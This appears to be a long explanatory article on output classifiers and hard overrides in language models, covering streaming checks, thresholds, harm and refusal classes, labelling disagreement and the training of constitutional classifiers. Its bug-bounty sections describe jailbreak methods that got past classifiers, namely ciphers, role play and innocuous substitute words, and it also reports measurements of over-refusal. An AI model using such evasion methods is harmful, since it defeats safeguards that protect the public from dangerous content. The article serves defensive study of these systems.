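# Output classifiers and hard overrides in language models

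## How a reply is produced and where a check can act

An output classifier is an automated check that assigns a language model's reply, or the exchange around it, to a class such as allowed or harmful. When the class is forbidden, a hard override suspends normal generation, regardless of what the model would have written next. The system cuts off, withholds or replaces the reply, or hands the request to another model. Developers add these checks to models already trained to refuse dangerous requests, because that training can fail. People keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get models to produce forbidden material. In *SoK*, a survey of such defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if it gets past both the model's own training and the external check.

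### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. An English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Anthropic's *Tokens* splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." into five tokens: "The", " token", "izer", " rocks" and the full stop.

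A language model generates a reply in a loop. On each pass, it takes all the text so far and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns these numbers into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* gives the example of "Mary had a little", for which the most likely continuation is "lamb". The software can always pick the most likely token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same request can produce different replies. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the loop cannot choose a token before the previous one exists. A check that runs before the reply is finished therefore cannot read the rest and can only estimate where the text is heading.

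Each pass also produces many intermediate numbers inside the network, called activations, which reflect what the model has computed about the request and the reply so far. The system normally uses them to produce the next token and then discards them, as Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, but a check can read them first.

Raschka lists three usual reasons for the loop to end: the model emits a special token that marks the end of the text, the reply reaches a maximum length, or the application around the model applies its own stopping rule. A hard override in the middle of a reply is a case of the third, because something outside the model ends the loop before the model has finished.

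Streaming means sending the reply to the user piece by piece while the loop is still running. OpenAI's guide to streaming prints a short reply as it arrives, in twelve pieces:

Why | don't | scientists | trust | atoms | ? | Because | they | make | up | everything | !

Without streaming, the server would produce all twelve before sending the joke, but with streaming, "Why" appears on the screen before "everything" has been generated. This saves a fraction of a second for a joke, and for an answer of several pages it lets the user start reading at once instead of waiting. It also means that a user may have read half of a reply before any check could be run on the whole reply.

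### Four places for a check

Wang and colleagues sort checks by whether they act before, during or after generation. Streaming makes it useful to divide the work on the model's output further, into checks on each piece and checks on the finished text. On the joke, the places are these:

| Place | Moment in the example | What the check can read | What a streaming user already has |
|---|---|---|---|
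| Before generation | Before "Why" exists | The request | Nothing |
| Inside the model | During any pass, including the first | Activations | The pieces sent so far |
| On each piece | After any of the twelve pieces | The reply up to that point | The pieces sent so far |
| On the finished reply | After the exclamation mark | The whole reply | The whole joke, unless the system held it back |

Checking a request before generation saves computation because a blocked request never reaches the model. But the reply can be hard to predict from the request. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Only a check on the reply can catch that recommendation. Attackers exploit the weakness of request checks, for instance by splitting a harmful request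 into parts that each look innocent.

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. The company that runs the model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model. A business that rents a closed model over the internet can check only the text.

Checks on each piece of a reply suit streaming best. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier built at Anthropic that estimates at every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the system can stop the reply partway through. A check on the finished reply can use all of the text, but it can't run until the reply is complete. OpenAI's streaming guide warns that partial replies may be harder to evaluate, and the moderation scores that OpenAI offers alongside a reply arrive only once the full output exists. An application that streams text and relies on those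 scores therefore shows the reply before checking it.

### From a score to a stop

A classifier here is a model that reads text or activations and returns a score for a class, often a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to a category, with one score for each category. A score of 0.9 for violence therefore means that the model is highly confident the text depicts violence, not that the violence is extreme.

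Some classifiers, known as guard models, are themselves language models, and their scores come from the same loop that generates any other text. Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues built at Meta, receives a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. The probability of that token is the score.

The threshold is the score above which the system flags an exchange. If *s*(*x*) is the score of some text *x* and *t* is the threshold, the system flags *x* when *s*(*x*) > *t*.

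Suppose a bank forbids its customer-service assistant to tell jokes, and a classifier scores each reply for jokes after every new piece of text. The assistant writes, "Why don't scientists trust atoms? Because they make up everything." In this invented example, the score after "Why" is 0.1, since almost anything could follow. After the question mark it is 0.6, because the sentence resembles a riddle, though a physics teacher might ask it seriously. After "everything" it is 0.95.

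With a threshold of 0.9, the system stops the reply at "everything", after the customer has seen the question and most of the answer. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it at the question mark, before the punchline, but would also stop a serious explanation that opened with the same question. Flagging a harmless exchange like this is a false alarm. A threshold of 0.99 lets the joke through. In a real system, the corresponding error is a missed harm, a harmful exchange that the system does not flag. With the same classifier scores, moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, so the developer needs a better classifier to reduce both.

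The false alarm rate, as Wang and colleagues define it, is the share of harmless requests that a check wrongly flags or blocks. Even a small rate matters because harmful requests are rare. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's users involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. A million such prompts would include about 400 cases of self-harm, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

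However they differ in design, all these systems go through four steps:

1. Assign a class. The developer has drawn up a list of classes, and the check relates the text to one or more of them ("joke").
2. Compute a score for that class (0.95).
3. Decide, usually by comparing the score with a threshold (0.95 is above 0.9, so flag).
4. Act on the decision (stop the stream).

A classifier's flag and a hard override are separate steps, and the distinction has practical consequences. OpenAI's moderation service returns scores and a flag without a hard override, so the model goes on generating as usual. OpenAI's guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic block, partly because a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself be flagged. In the system that Sharma and colleagues tested, a flag was supposed to stop the text at once. For a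 time, however, an implementation error let some participants in their bug-bounty programme receive up to 128 more tokens, or nearly a hundred English words, after the classifier had flagged the output. One participant's report looked at first like a complete jailbreak, although the classifier had worked and only the stop had failed.

Systems differ in what they do when a check blocks a reply. In the formal scheme of Wang and colleagues, a check returns either "allow" or "block", and the system replaces a blocked reply with a safe one, such as a short apology. Other systems stop without substituting another reply.

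### Three events that users call a refusal

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes three events that people who don't get the help they asked for would usually describe as the model refusing.

A trained refusal is text that the model writes itself because its training made that response to the request likely. For example, a bank's assistant might answer a request for a joke by saying that it would rather talk about mortgages. The model generates the refusal token by token and ends it as it would any other reply, and the surrounding software treats it the same way.

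A classifier stop occurs when a classifier, rather than the model, ends a reply. It can happen mid-sentence, or before the first word if the classifier flags the request itself. Anthropic's system marks the response with a special stop signal but still returns it as successful, so a developer who counts only errors will miss the stop.

When a request's input fails one of the server's checks, the server rejects the request as invalid and returns an error code instead of a reply. Anthropic groups certain copyright checks with these, so not every such error is caused by bad formatting.

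The remedies differ too. Resending a stopped request to the same model usually leads to another stop, but a different model may well answer it. An invalid request needs correcting. Changing the model's training would alter its trained refusals but not the classifier.

The interfaces cause part of the confusion. In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that a classifier stop came with no message and that they had to write one for their users. The current version gives the policy area behind most stops. An application can still show only a single apologetic sentence, so the user can't tell which event occurred.

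Researchers can also mistake a filter's block for a model's refusal. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a test of AI agents on biology tasks, traced two-thirds of a set of refusals, or 40% of all tasks, to a filter that blocked the request before the model could respond. The other third, 20% of all tasks, were the models' own refusals. Counting both kinds as model refusals would have tripled the models' total. The filter also left only a small sample of cases in which a model had responded for itself, so the researchers call their estimates of the models' own judgement preliminary.

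### From moderation services to per-category classifiers

The first checks of this kind came from the moderation of online comments. Services such as Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, and the OpenAI moderation service that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 scored text against a fixed list of categories. OpenAI still offers its service for free, now with thirteen categories, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Inan and colleagues argued in 2023 that such tools suited chatbots poorly because none of them treated a user's message and a chatbot's reply as separate problems, their policies were fixed, customers could not retrain them, and the models behind them were small. Meta responded with Llama Guard, a general language model with seven billion parameters, retrained on about 10,500 labelled examples of prompts and replies.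 It takes its rules as part of its input, so a developer can change them without retraining the model. Many other systems followed, and the survey by Wang and colleagues lists more than forty from 2022 to 2025, with guard models as one family among them.

In 2025 Sharma and colleagues introduced classifiers trained on examples that a language model had generated from a written set of rules, a "constitution". Anthropic first used them narrowly. The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. The company's next design read the request and the reply together and used activations for an initial screening that took little compute. By late 2026 the classifiers covered much more. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5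 and several other models, with separate categories for cyberattacks, biological harm, help in developing competing AI models and attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning, plus a general category for other policy violations. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four kinds of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign, because the same search for software flaws can serve a defender or an attacker.

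## The classes a reply can be assigned to

Classes are of two kinds. Content classes describe what a text contains, such as violence or instructions for a crime. Behaviour classes describe what the model did with the request, such as complying or refusing. One reply can have a label of each kind. For example, a refusal that quotes a threat may also be labelled as threatening content.

### Content classes

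The thirteen categories of OpenAI's moderation service form six groups, each with a broad category and one or two narrower ones.

| Group | What the broad category covers | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Threatening |
| Hate | Hate based on race, gender, religion and similar traits | Threatening |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting | Violent |
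| Self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm | Intent; instructions |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, but not sex education | Minors |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Graphic |

A reply that expresses hatred of chess players is classed as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group. A news report about a battle is classed as violence because it depicts death, although few applications would want to block it.

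OpenAI's *Upgrading the moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the service's scores as calibrated to the likelihood that the content matches the category. If the calibration were perfect, about 80 of every 100 texts with a violence score of 0.8 would depict violence. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds at which the service flags content, and they need not be 0.5. In a forum post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported that the service had flagged an image for violence at a score of about 0.35.

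Some users want a single number. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, take the highest score in any category:

*h*(*y*) = max over categories *c* of *s<sub>c</sub>*(*y*)

A reply that scores 0.1 for hate and 0.7 for violence gets an overall score of 0.7. A single score is convenient, but it treats 0.7 for violence and 0.7 for sexual content about minors as equally serious, and most developers would want a much lower threshold for the second.

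The categories also differ in how well the model detects them. OpenAI measured this in September 2024 using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flags that are correct and the share of true cases that the model catches. A perfect score is 1. Sexual content scored 0.950 and threatening harassment 0.637. In all six groups, the narrower categories scored lower than the broad one. This may be partly because the narrower categories are rarer, since the measure tends to be lower for rare classes.

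A yes-or-no label forces a decision on text that one application would allow and another would block. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team that adds a third class, controversial, between safe and unsafe. Unsafe content is harmful in most scenarios, and safe content is harmless in most. Whether controversial content is harmful depends on the context or on whose rules apply. Developers choose either a strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe.

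The team had few controversial examples to train on, so they used disagreement between models to identify them. They split their data into two halves and trained two models on each half, with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model tended to flag borderline text and the other to allow it. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team classed an example as controversial if the two labels differed.

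The choice of mode can matter more than the quality of the classifier. On requests from Aegis, a public test set with strict labels, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. These are F1 scores out of 100, which fall with both false alarms and missed harm. On OpenAI's test set, which has more permissive labels, the model scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. For English replies, the scores in the two modes never differed by much more than six points, so people seem to disagree more about which requests are acceptable than about which replies are.

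Qwen3Guard's categories also differ from OpenAI's. They include copyright violation, politically sensitive topics, and jailbreaks. The jailbreak category applies only to requests, because a jailbreak matters in a reply only for the harmful content it produces.

Anthropic's classifiers cover five policy areas, labeled in its responses as `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm` (competing AI models), `reasoning_extraction` and `general_harms`. If a block fits none of these, the response gives no category. A forbidden class can be anything the developer has a reason to stop, even if it poses no danger to the public. For example, Anthropic restricts help with competing models in its commercial terms.

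Anthropic's response gives no score with the category, so the customer can't adjust the threshold, as a developer who uses OpenAI's service can.

### Behaviour classes

Content labels alone can't distinguish a useful harmless answer from a refusal, because both are safe. The Qwen team trained a small model with a reward that depended only on whether Qwen3Guard judged its output safe. On a test set of mostly harmful requests, an independent guard model rated every reply safe, but the refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate was 5.3%. The same guard model rated 98.1% of those replies safe, though another judge rated 86.5% safe.

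*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes separate policies for classifying requests and choosing replies. The content policy sorts requests into categories, and the behaviour policy gives each category a response type. In the paper's simplified example, a request for advice on committing a crime should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who says they want to end their life should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges how they feel but declines to describe methods. A request to translate or classify hateful text should get compliance, because the user isn't asking for new hateful text.

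To recognise these types automatically, Mu and colleagues broke them into yes-or-no propositions, such as whether a reply contains an apology, judges the user or answers any part of the request. A language model checked each one separately. The largest model they tried was right 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

A year later OpenAI added a class between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, started from two requests for the same technical data on igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second, whose wording sounded more suspicious. Either the answer was dangerous both times or it was dangerous neither time. They therefore moved the line from the request to the reply and asked whether the reply would materially lower the barrier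 to harm. Their scheme has three response modes:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail when the topic is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and suggests alternatives

A question about how car thieves work, for instance, may get a broad overview of well-known methods. A user who announces an intention to blow up a building should get a refusal even if the information requested is general. (How developers train a model to choose among the modes is a matter for a later section.)

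Suppose a user writes, "My father died and I need to get into his email. How do I do that?" The request may be honest, or it may come from someone who wants to read a stranger's messages. These invented replies show the five behaviour classes used from here on:

| Class | What the reply does | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Delivers everything the user asked for | Complete steps for getting past the password and the second security check |
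| Partial compliance | Delivers a recognisable part of it | Steps for the password only |
| Safe completion | Helps as far as the rules allow and leaves out detail that could enable harm | An explanation of how email providers deal with the accounts of customers who have died |
| Soft refusal | Declines, with attention to the user's situation | Condolences, then a statement that the model can't help |
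| Hard refusal | Declines briefly | One sentence of apology and refusal |

Partial compliance can still be harmful, since half the steps may be enough for an intruder. A safe completion leaves out detail because it could cause harm.

Researchers do not agree on the borders between these classes, so three studies could report three different refusal rates for the same replies. The user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines partial compliance as general information that nobody could act on, with no explicit refusal. This is close to a safe completion, but the study counts it as a type of refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biology requests, puts partial compliance in a "soft refusal" band and leaves it out of the main refusal rate. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as compliance.

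Li and colleagues classify a reply by the help it actually gives, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway. They sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, which complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partially in 4%, and did not comply in 77%. A safety filter blocked the other 2%, which they counted separately from the models' own replies. Of the non-compliant replies, 39% contained substantial help of a different kind, which they link to safe completion. The scheme therefore labels many safe completions as non-compliant, and a classifier trained on such labels to detect non-compliance would flag them along with hard refusals.

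### When the request and the reply fall into different classes

A request has a content class of its own, and it need not match the class of the reply. All four combinations occur, as these invented cases show:

| | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | "How do I clean a paintbrush?" The model suggests soap and warm water. | "How can I clean my bathroom faster?" The model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which releases a toxic gas. |
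| **Harmful request** | "Write a letter that scares my neighbour into moving." The model declines and suggests mediation. | The same request. The model writes the letter. |

A check on the request alone would block both cases in the bottom row, including the one with a harmless reply.

A prompt's label often differs from its reply's label. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families about 6,000 prompts from four public collections, each already labelled benign or malicious. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. The two labels matched in only 50.46% of the 41,944 pairs of prompt and reply, little better than chance. The collections labelled 53% of the prompts malicious, but the judge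 found only 3.66% of the replies harmful.

Whether a prompt drew a harmful reply also depended on the model. The share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.19% for the largest Gemma. On 509 of the prompts, at least one model failed. On 159 of these, exactly one model failed, and on only 18 (3.5%), all seven failed. A label given to a prompt before a model is chosen can't reflect these differences.

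The 50% figure needs care, though, because "malicious" meant different things in different collections. In one it meant a harmful instruction, and in two others it meant a prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions and may not ask for anything dangerous. By the study's counts, 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious prompts were from the injection collections and only 520 were from the collection of harmful instructions. Much of the mismatch therefore reflects the two definitions of malice rather than models refusing dangerous requests. This problem doesn't affect the variation between models, which was measured by comparing replies with replies. All seven models were fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the largest commercial models. The study is also of little use for understanding accidents like the bleach, because a reply counted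 as harmful only if it complied with a malicious intent.

### How labels are made and how often annotators disagree

A classifier learns its classes from labelled examples, so what counts as harmful depends in practice on the people or models that label them. OpenAI uses expert annotators, data from real use and synthetic examples. The Qwen team had over 1.19 million examples, too many to label by hand, so it labelled each one by a vote among several Qwen models and checked the results against a small hand-labelled set. Mishra and colleagues used one model to label everything and had two people check 1,050 pairs.

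Annotators usually work from a codebook with rules for awkward cases. *CompOrca* (2026) is a collection of replies labelled for compliance. Under its codebook, a warning followed by a genuine attempt counts as compliance, and so does a confident wrong answer. Sending the user to a professional instead of answering counts as non-compliance. If a reply breaks off, annotators judge what they can see, so a reply that a classifier stopped after several useful steps could still count as compliance.

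The plain percentage of matching labels makes annotators look more reliable than they are, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two people who checked Mishra and colleagues' labels agreed on 92.57% of the pairs. One called 161 of the 1,050 replies harmful and the other 103, and at those rates they would have agreed 77.9% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), or about 0.66.

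Behaviour seems easier to label than harm. Three annotators labelled each item in the test set for *WildGuard* (2024), a guard model. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.72 on whether the reply was a refusal, 0.55 on whether the request was harmful and 0.50 on whether the reply was harmful. Li and colleagues report perfect agreement (1.0) on compliance, but their two annotators were co-authors who had refined the scheme together over three pilot rounds, so outsiders would probably agree less.

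Even with a written rule, people and language models don't always classify a reply the same way. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set labelled by a language model, ten people judged each item after reading it with the exact rule it might break. Individual judgements matched the model's label on 72.6% of replies, and the majority judgement matched it on 82.7%.

Annotators disagree mostly about where to draw the line between safe and harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on prompts chosen because they were borderline, and annotators who differed were usually one step apart on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. If the threshold for blocking falls between two annotators' ratings, though, even a one-step difference determines whether a reply is allowed or blocked.

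Using models instead of people to label replies doesn't remove disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of language models as annotators of one public dataset, and each pair gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the samples. Finished guard models also disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), agreement between pairs of automated judges, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. One judge flagged few replies about cyberattacks but many about chemical weapons, so changing the judge can change which categories look dangerous.

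Detailed written definitions, like those in a classifier's constitution, make model labels more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared labels from three models and three people in three categories. The models, which all read the same definitions, were unanimous more often than the people in every category. But models can share a mistake, so unanimity doesn't prove that a label is right.

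### One label for the exchange or one for each token

All the labels so far apply to a whole request or a whole reply. Stopping a reply partway requires knowing where it turns harmful, which a single label doesn't show. If the bathroom reply reads "For a faster clean, mix bleach with ammonia and scrub", the label "unsafe" applies to "For a faster clean" as much as to "mix bleach with ammonia".

The Qwen team used two tests to derive token labels from reply labels. They cut an unsafe reply off at each token and had several models continue it many times. The token passed the first test if Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the completed replies unsafe or controversial. In the second test, another model judged only the text up to the cut, without guessing what might follow. The first token to pass both tests and every token after it took the label of the whole reply, and all earlier tokens counted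 as safe.

In the bathroom reply, "mix bleach with" might continue with "water" or "ammonia", so perhaps 40% of the continuations would be unsafe and the token "with" would fail the first test. "Ammonia" would pass both tests and be classed as unsafe. The words "and scrub" after it would then be classed as unsafe too, although scrubbing is harmless.

The second test covers cases like the threatening letter, where the user has asked for a threat. Nearly every continuation of "Dear neighbour" might contain one, but the two words are harmless, so they are safe under the Qwen team's definition. Sharma and colleagues' classifier also scores every token, but it predicts the harmfulness of the complete reply, so a high score at "Dear neighbour" would be correct.

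People also find it hard to label individual tokens. Annotators agreed so poorly that the Qwen team asked them to mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead, and discarded the samples on which they still disagreed. The remaining samples are probably the clearer ones, so scores on them may overstate how well a classifier performs.

To compare a token-level classifier with an ordinary one, researchers combine its decisions into one label for the whole reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a reply as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. Under this rule, longer harmless replies are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. If the errors were independent, a harmless reply of 1,000 tokens would have about a 9.5% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>). Errors tend to cluster on neighbouring tokens, so the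 real figure would be lower, but a tiny error rate per token can still produce a large one per reply.

### From a class to an action

The same class can lead to different actions. OpenAI suggests that developers use its moderation results to filter content, send it to a human reviewer or take action against an account. Anthropic sets its safeguards separately for each model and category, so the same kind of request may go to a less capable model in one case and get no answer in another. For `reasoning_extraction`, there is no recommended substitute model, and the developer has to reword the prompt.

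Qwen3Guard lets the developer decide how to handle controversial text. Strict mode treats it as unsafe, which adds a safety margin by including content that is probably harmless. Software also needs a rule for when a guard model returns no readable output. The library documented in Mozilla.ai's *qwen3 guard* blocks the text in that case.

The table gives the usual pairings. Limited answers and refusals come from the model, and stops and reroutes from the system around it.

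| Class | Action | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe content | Allow | The reply as the model wrote it |
| Controversial content | Allow in loose mode, block in strict mode | The reply, or nothing |
| Restricted topic, no clear intent to harm | Answer with limits | A safe completion |
| Request for advice on committing a crime | Refuse | A hard refusal |
| Stated wish to self-harm | Refuse | A soft refusal |
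| Forbidden content in a reply under way | Stop | At most the part already sent |
| `cyber` | Reroute if the developer has set this up, otherwise stop | Another model's answer, or none |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Stop | No full answer until the developer changes the prompt |
| No readable label | Block | Nothing |

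## Training a classifier and setting its threshold

A class such as "help with chemical weapons" starts as a few lines of text, which a classifier has to apply to exchanges their writers didn't foresee. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, show how developers turn such a description into a working classifier. The system had one classifier for the user's input and one for the model's output. The version described here covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

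### From written rules to a trained model

Training starts with the constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier must flag and what it must let through. It allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. The harmful part of the chemical-weapons constitution covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the checks on buying them. The harmless part is longer. It covers everyday chemistry (such as the properties of cleaning products), topics with no chemistry in them (such as making a sandwich), and crimes unrelated to chemistry. A request for a phishing scam counts as harmless because this classifier looks only for chemical weapons. Some harmless entries use the same words as harmful ones ("purification of natural gas"), presumably so that the classifier can't rely on single words.

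A language model then writes the examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. It wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless replies to each request. A second check removed any refusals the model had still written. An apology left among the harmful replies would have taught the classifier to flag apologies.

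The label for each of these exchanges follows from the rule that produced the text, so nobody has to label them one by one. The researchers added a pool of harmless requests, which came from contractors rather than customer conversations. The prototype also trained on attacks that a model had invented. The researchers left these out of the later version because the supposedly benign ones were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the data noisy.

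Software then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Each variant keeps the label of the original example. Classifiers trained with more kinds of variation generally caught more attacks.

Later work shows how much wording matters. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Qwen3Guard caught only 24% of the test requests that the guarded model would have answered. Training it on all three versions of harmful requests raised this to 98%, but the guard then flagged more harmless text. When the training data also included harmless requests reworded in the same way, it caught 89% and raised fewer false alarms.

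Fine-tuning uses the labelled examples to train an existing language model further on one task. The input classifier reads a conversation inside a template that asks about dangerous chemistry and ends with "The dialog was". Training adjusts the model until the correct ending, harmful or not harmful, is the most likely one. The output classifier instead gives a number after every token. Sharma and colleagues found this design less accurate, but chose it because it is easy to use on a reply that is still streaming.

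Both classifiers started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, that had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Versions with that training made worse classifiers, probably because they had already learned a different idea of harm. For instance, a model that treats all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn this to apply a rule about chemical weapons.

At this point the classifiers produce scores, but nothing decides which score stops a reply. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms:

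- at most 0.5 percentage points of added false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations
- at most 5% on single requests from WildChat
- at most 5 added points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous

These limits explain why examples generated from the *harmless* rules improved the classifiers' ability to stop attacks by over 40%. A classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions. The developer then has to raise the threshold to stay within the limits, and real attacks score below it.

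### What the 2025 classifiers achieved

The prototype was too strict to use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. In the bug-bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and nobody found one method that got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. The high refusal rate weakens this evidence, because a system that refuses almost half of its traffic is much easier to defend.

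The later version was more practical. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to rule out chance.

The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all of the extra cost came from processing the input a second time. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the classifier, with no special training, cost more and caught fewer attacks, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples.

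The small rise in refusals was an average over all subjects, and false alarms were more common in chemistry. The false alarm rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on those from GPQA, a test written for specialists. When Sharma and colleagues held the catch rate fixed, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on such questions, so part of the problem was a small model's limited ability to interpret advanced chemistry.

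In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. One of the four used a method that Sharma and colleagues judged a universal jailbreak, meaning that it worked across all the questions. Successful attackers used ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, such as "water" for the name of a nerve agent.

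The public test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have retrained them once an attack appeared. The result still shows that 4.4% on a fixed list of attacks doesn't mean that a determined person fails 95.6% of the time. An attacker can keep trying until something works, then use it again. (A 2026 successor, which a later section describes, brought the added compute down to about 1%.)

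### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

A classifier trained this way infers the rules from examples, not from the text of its policy, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out about traditional classifiers in general. Changing a rule therefore means producing new examples and training again. After Anthropic rewrote its biology constitution in August 2026, it still had to do both to update the classifier.

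OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy from the developer along with the text to classify, and reasons in writing about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. A gaming forum could paste in a rule against discussing cheats and start classifying posts with it the same day. Llama Guard already took a list of categories as input, but it answered without reasoning first. gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

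OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one when each had to apply several policies at once. A larger internal OpenAI model, Safety Reasoner, reached 52.2%. A text counted as correct only if the model got every policy right, so these figures understate how accurate the models were on individual policies. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right 47% of the time if its errors were independent. On the moderation test set that OpenAI published in 2022, both gpt-oss-safeguard models had an F1 score of 82.9.

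Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), from the company Reflection, made a more direct comparison in *Iris Content Guard*. They trained a classifier on one fixed policy with 14 categories and compared it with gpt-oss-safeguard, which received the same policy in its prompt. Their classifier reads a text once and returns a score for each category without generating any text.

| | Iris Content Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20b | gpt-oss-safeguard, 120b |
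|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on requests | 88.8 | 76.5 | 74.7 |
| F1 on replies | 89.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 |
| Harmful requests caught, at most 5% false alarms | 78.6% | 66.1% | 62.3% |
| Harmful replies caught, at most 5% false alarms | 93.2% | 35.4% | 31.0% |
| Compute per item, relative to Iris | 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

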